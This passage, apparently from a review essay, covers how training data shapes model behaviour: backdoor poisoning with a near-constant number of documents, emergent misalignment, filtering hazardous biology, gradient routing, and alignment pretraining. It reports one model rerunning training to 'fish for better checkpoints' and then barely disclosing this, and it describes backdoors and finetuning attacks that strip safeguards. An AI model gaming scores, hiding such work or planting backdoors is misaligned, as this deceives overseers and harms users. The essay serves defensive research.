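An attacker who can add documents to the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. But larger models learn from fewer examples, so Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number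 of documents might be enough.

Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added to their training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, the trigger made models of every size write gibberish, but with 100 this backdoor did not work. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

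Souly and colleagues asked whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data, and they did not estimate the required number beforehand. They tested three numbers, and 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and may change a little with model size. Anyone can now forecast that 250 documents would also be enough for a much larger model, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. The experiments also used a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share when the team finetuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

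This is hard to reconcile with the Hubble models, where dilution clearly reduced memorization. Model size can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text for their two smallest sizes and saw little difference. Perhaps a trigger is so unusual that ordinary text rarely overwrites what the model has learned about it, whereas a biography shares its words and sentence patterns with millions of other documents. Inserting both kinds of text in the same training runs would test this.

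### How the work of correction grows

A related question is how much work it takes to remove a fault as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a separate power law for each kind of fault,

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the size of the model and B is the effort needed to bring the fault below a fixed level. In existing data on small Pythia classifiers, the training compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with an exponent of 0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much.

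Canale then ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated. It was 0.89 for correcting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Removing a planted backdoor took 128 to 256 examples when the trigger was known, but the backdoor survived ordinary safety training at four of the five model sizes.

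Canale registered the analysis and the rules for interpreting it in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient method afterwards. The exponents all came from fitting, and nobody has yet used one to forecast the effort for a larger model. Such a forecast might well be too low. Suppose a fault has two sources, so that the effort is 10·N^0.5 + N^1.2. Near N = 1 the curve looks like a power law with an exponent of 0.56, but at N = 1000 the exponent is 1.15. In the pilot, the slopes for false answers and stated dispositions did get steeper among the larger models.

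### Rare harmful answers

Some failures are so rare that testing before release will probably miss them, but they will occur among millions of real requests. A request the model normally refuses may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this probability for each request in a small test set and extrapolates from the riskiest ones.

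If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest request one would expect among n, their law is

−ln Q(n) = K/n^b

where K and b are fitted constants. It has the same form as the direct formula for benchmark scores, with the number of requests in place of compute. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln Q by 0.71. The riskiest of 1,000 would then succeed about once in 700 tries, the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 26.

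The form of the law comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Jones and colleagues fitted the constants to the ten riskiest requests in samples of 100 to 1,000, then forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested this on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

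These forecasts covered requests that the fit had not used, but they concern a finished model. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers. A developer could repeat the measurement at successive checkpoints to watch a risk grow, but the law does not describe how further training will change K or b.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Experts were surprised when a model finetuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned, so researchers have since looked for warning signs. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues found that the directions responsible for misalignment form within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the size of the gradient peaks well before the behaviour changes. This peak could serve as an early warning, but someone would have to check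 how often it appears in runs that stay harmless, as Howe did for induction heads.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the models it studied learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Severity correlated with model size at 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the correlation is a poor basis for forecasting what a particular larger model will do.

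Measurements of misalignment are also unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Forecasts of when misalignment begins therefore can't be much more precise than the definition of misalignment they use.

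The clearest attempt at prediction before training is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, before and after. For each combination, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that finetuning would clearly increase the failure. Their best one combines four signals:

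- how often this failure had increased in other finetuning runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it, in the judgement of a language model that reads the data
- the strongest push towards any of the failures in the same dataset
- how often the target model already chose the bad answer before finetuning.

They fitted the weights for these signals on the 12 weaker models, then forecast results for the five strongest models on datasets left out of the fit. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it did not, the forecaster ranked the first higher 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Leading language models scored 48% to 65% when asked directly. Most of the forecaster's accuracy came from the third signal, which fits the view that narrow training instils a general tendency to misbehave.

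This modestly meets the first of Biderman and colleagues' three levels, since the forecasts are made before any training and cover new models and new data. It explains less, because the forecaster relies on another model's judgement of the data. The outcomes were measured with multiple-choice questions after finetuning on 1,000 examples, so the method may not work for open conversation or reinforcement learning.

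On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right about 70% of the time. In the full test set, only about 22% of the combinations led to a clear increase. If its error rate is the same for both outcomes, it would flag 39 of every 100 combinations in the full set, and only about 15 of those would be real problems. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which datasets to inspect first, but not to approve one without testing the trained model.

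## Changing and designing the training run

A developer who knows that a dataset will probably cause trouble still has to work out what to change. The obvious remedy is to leave the text out, which works fairly well for hazardous knowledge. Researchers have also controlled which weights learn from a text, added documents written to shape a model's conduct, and calculated which examples would produce a particular circuit. They chose nearly all of these changes before the run began. Biderman and colleagues' term for this is design, as opposed to intervention, which would mean noticing a problem during a run and redirecting it.

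### Leaving hazardous text out

Anyone can download an open-weight model and finetune away its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, and tested whether this ignorance would last longer than a safeguard added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous topics. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier can then pick out those that are really about hazardous topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged.

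Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as dangerous viruses. A model can score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they also had the model rate each answer separately. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on general tests.

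The team then finetuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which had failed within several hundred steps in earlier studies. Even finetuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

This is design in a modest sense, because O'Brien and colleagues chose a property and built a run that produced it. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing knowledge. Filtering also seems less suited to behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come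 from a small set of documents, whereas a general tendency doesn't depend on any particular facts.

### Pushing the knowledge out during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring a model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the counts in millions.

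| Weights | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with opposing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, acquiring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after the opposing steps as after filtering alone, but only 1.5 times as much when unlearning was applied after training. The advantage grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi used weaker opposing steps for the largest model, so the four sizes are a weak basis for extrapolation. When they continued the attack well beyond two million tokens, which is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining, the model ended up no worse at medical questions than the one trained with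 single tokens filtered out.

Filtering alone withstood only 100,000 tokens of finetuning here, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured recovery differently, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about a virus. A claim that a safeguard resists a certain amount of finetuning therefore means little without a definition of recovery.

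### Choosing which weights learn

Filters miss some documents, and the model then learns from them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on the hazardous text but confining what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they could later delete. They replace a layer's output a with

a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but the training program treats it as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The network's answer is therefore the same for any m. When m is 0, however, no gradient passes back through a, so the weights that produced it don't learn from that example.

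Suppose the network from the first section has two weights instead of one, with output (w₁ + w₂)x, and both start at 0.5. The input 2 should give the output 6, as before. An ordinary step at a learning rate of 0.05 raises both weights to 1.3. If a mask blocks the gradient to w₁, only w₂ moves, and further steps take it to 2.5, where the output is correct. Deleting w₂ then removes everything the network learned from the example.

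Suppose an unlabelled copy of the example appears before the deletion, and the program allows it to update both weights. The output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and w₁ still doesn't change. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and they think it also happens with related text, not just exact copies.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. The method sent the learning from certain words in the forest stories to extra neurons, which were deleted after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the model's skill at predicting forest stories than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after finetuning on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering worked best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at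 other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

One experiment routed 20 words such as "virus" and "RNA" to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on hazardous biology, so the damage was hardly selective at first. A little finetuning on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces an improved version of the method and tests it by removing knowledge of biology from models trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the new version removed biology with less harm to knowledge of other subjects than filtering did.

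Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on behaviour. An agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, but the reward program could detect which it had reached only in some episodes. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost in those episodes and went to nearby ghosts in the others. Cloud and colleagues instead routed labelled diamond episodes and labelled ghost episodes to separate parts of the network, then used only the diamond part. With 5% of the squares labelled, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels. The grid is a toy, but an agent that misbehaves only when unobserved is closer to what worries safety researchers than a forgotten fact is.

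### Supplying the trait from outside

Finetuning can change a model's character as a side effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, can prevent this. Researchers average a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and again when it does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Subtracting it from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait.

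Developers can also add the vector during finetuning, following the same logic as absorption. Suppose the target output is 6 and the model gives 2. If something outside the weights adds 4, the error is zero and the weights don't change. After finetuning, the developer removes the 4 and the output returns to 2. The model also learns useful things from real data, so the vector should supply only the part of the change that lies along the unwanted trait.

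Developers can also use the same vector to monitor a trait. If they saw flattery increasing partway through finetuning, they could start adding the vector then, which would be a true intervention. But they would need to have suspected the right trait and found its direction beforehand.

### Writing text about good conduct

Pretraining text includes a lot about AI, from film villains to research on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first saw ordinary web text, and the second saw the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third saw ordinary text plus a small share of synthetic documents, about 1%, that showed AIs behaving badly. The fourth saw ordinary text plus a similar share that showed AIs behaving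 well.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
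|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The good-conduct documents helped just as much in situations they did not cover, so the model had not simply memorized answers. The difference also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the good-conduct model 9%.

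The evidence that documents about bad conduct do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% may only mean that it had no preference. These documents made no difference in the other situations, and after post-training, the model that had seen them behaved better than the ordinary one. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI has a bad influence. It also suggests that filtering can change some tendencies as well as remove knowledge.

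This is one of the clearest attempts to design a model's conduct. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each recipe, and their error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompt, so we don't know how often another seed would give 9%. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. However, adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points.

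Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They rewrote harmful text to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and tagged harmful passages. They introduced this material to models with 1.7 billion weights at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models given the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. But introducing the material at the start was best when the program that generated answers dropped any continuation likely to lead to a danger tag.

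The best schedule therefore depends on how a developer will run the model. Sam and colleagues note that intuition could have supported either an early or a late start. Glarou and Jaggi also found that starting their opposing steps later made medical knowledge harder to regain, although the advantage was smaller in a model with 521 million weights than in smaller models.

### Working back from a structure to the data

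All these methods start with an idea about which text matters. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead try to calculate it. Let h list the weights given to different kinds of training text, and let μ list measurements of the network's parts. Each measurement reflects how freely a part's weights can vary before the loss rises, much as the local learning coefficient does for a whole network. For small changes,

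dμ = χ dh

The matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, which say how much each measurement changes when one kind of text gets more weight. Wang and Murfet estimate χ from trained models and then solve the equation backwards:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in the network.

Suppose one more unit of repeated phrases raises the measurement for induction heads by 4 and the measurement for other heads by 1, while one more unit of word endings raises only the measurement for other heads, by 2. To raise the induction-head measurement by 1 without changing the other, the developer would add 0.25 units of repeated phrases and remove 0.125 units of word endings.

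In a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet used this method to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads, then trained new models with those tokens weighted differently. Induction heads hardly formed in any of the four seeds when the tokens had zero weight, and they formed earlier and more strongly when the tokens had four times the normal weight. This confirms the formula but is a weak test of it, because the tokens were mostly repeated phrases, which anyone who knew how induction heads work would have chosen without the formula.

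In the other experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. No training example had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Singular learning theory predicts that training will favour whichever solution has the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, and made those examples more common in the training data.

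Researchers trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the strings missing from the training data. On this test, a model that checks nesting would score 1 and a model that counts would score 0. The average score was 0.31 for models trained on the original data. On data meant to favour counting, all 100 models learned to count, and the average was 0.004. On data meant to favour nesting, the average rose only to 0.50.

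Producing the same rule in 100 out of 100 models is the most reliable design result of these trials, and a theory predicted it, but the reliable recipe was for the cruder rule. The predicted mechanism was also partly wrong. The data meant to favour nesting should have raised the coefficient for counting, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered the one for nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the equation, which holds only for small changes. They also needed models that had already learned each rule to measure the susceptibilities. To use the method against deception, a developer would presumably need an honest model and a deceptive one that behaved identically on the training data.

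### Two meanings of "responsible"

Choosing training data requires knowing what would happen without it. Data attribution methods, which trace a behaviour to training examples, show this only if they estimate the effect of retraining without an example, rather than the example's contribution to one particular run.

A one-weight network shows how much an example's effect can depend on when it appears in training. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards the current example's target. If the targets are 0, 0, 0 and 8, in that order, the weight ends at 4. If the 8 comes first, the weight ends at 0.5, because the later steps shrink the 8's effect. The average over the four possible positions is about 1.9. Without the 8, the weight stays at 0, so each of these values measures the effect of including it.

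The last example therefore accounts for 4 in this run, which is the right number for explaining or repairing this model. A developer who plans to reshuffle the data and train again should expect a difference of only about 1.9 from removing the example. Someone who used the first number to choose data would spend too much effort removing documents that happened to come late.

The effects of individual documents also don't simply add up. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless, but removing all ten may prevent the model from learning the fact. This is one reason a model can still learn a subject from a corpus after a filter has judged each document separately.

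The surest way to find the causal effect of training data is to train twice and change only the data, as Tice and colleagues did. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so nobody can do this for every document. Attribution methods and susceptibilities approximate the effect with less compute, but as the brackets showed, an approximation that is accurate for small changes can give the wrong mechanism for large ones.

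### When later repair is good enough

The main argument for changing pretraining is that later fixes don't last. The finetuning attacks support this, as does evidence cited by Biderman and colleagues that bias acquired in pretraining persists through finetuning. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, which would explain why it is so easy to get around.

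In *Deep Ignorance*, however, filtering did slightly worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking also stopped models from using an answer supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. Using both gave the best protection overall, although no model withstood finetuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

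The better choice also depends on who the attacker is. Resistance to finetuning matters more for weights that anyone can download than for a company that keeps its weights private and controls who can finetune them. Even for open models, O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of finetuning isn't much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker's main expense might be finding good data. And if a company discovers a fault after training, repairing the model costs far less than pretraining it again.

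The comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* is somewhat unfair to post-training because the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content. A fairer test would use equally relevant examples at both stages.

### Searching for a recipe

Simon and colleagues concede that people still find training methods largely by trial and error. If AI agents can do the trial and error faster, a developer might not need a theory.

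In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen this method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human-designed method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable's method failed to improve performance.

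Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it, so finding the idea was not the only obstacle. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a broader test in which five models had 12 hours and high-end GPUs for 25 machine learning research problems. All five fell below the test's target.

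AI agents do much better when they can easily check their progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one piece of GPU code over 15% faster than the best human versions. AI systems have also contributed to recent records in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The essay treats human contributions to the contest as deeper, such as the Muon optimizer, which cut training time by 21%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that success on tasks with easily verified answers is weak evidence of success in open-ended research. These limits may not last. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

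Even a much better search might not produce understanding. Biderman and colleagues object that if the research process becomes a black box, developers will only get faster at producing models whose failures they can't anticipate. But understanding can come after a recipe is in use. Muon was in use before theorists showed, in simplified models, that such an optimizer can change the order in which a network learns. A recipe starts to count as understood when somebody can correctly predict where it will fail.

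A search also needs a score that takes little compute to calculate after every trial. Each model in Epoch's test had less than a sixth of the GPU-hours that one of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took, so searching through hundreds of pretraining recipes at that size would take a very large amount of compute. For a property such as the tendency to evade a monitor, nobody has a score reliable enough to search on, and an agent that exploits random noise to raise its results would probably exploit the flaws in an unreliable score too.
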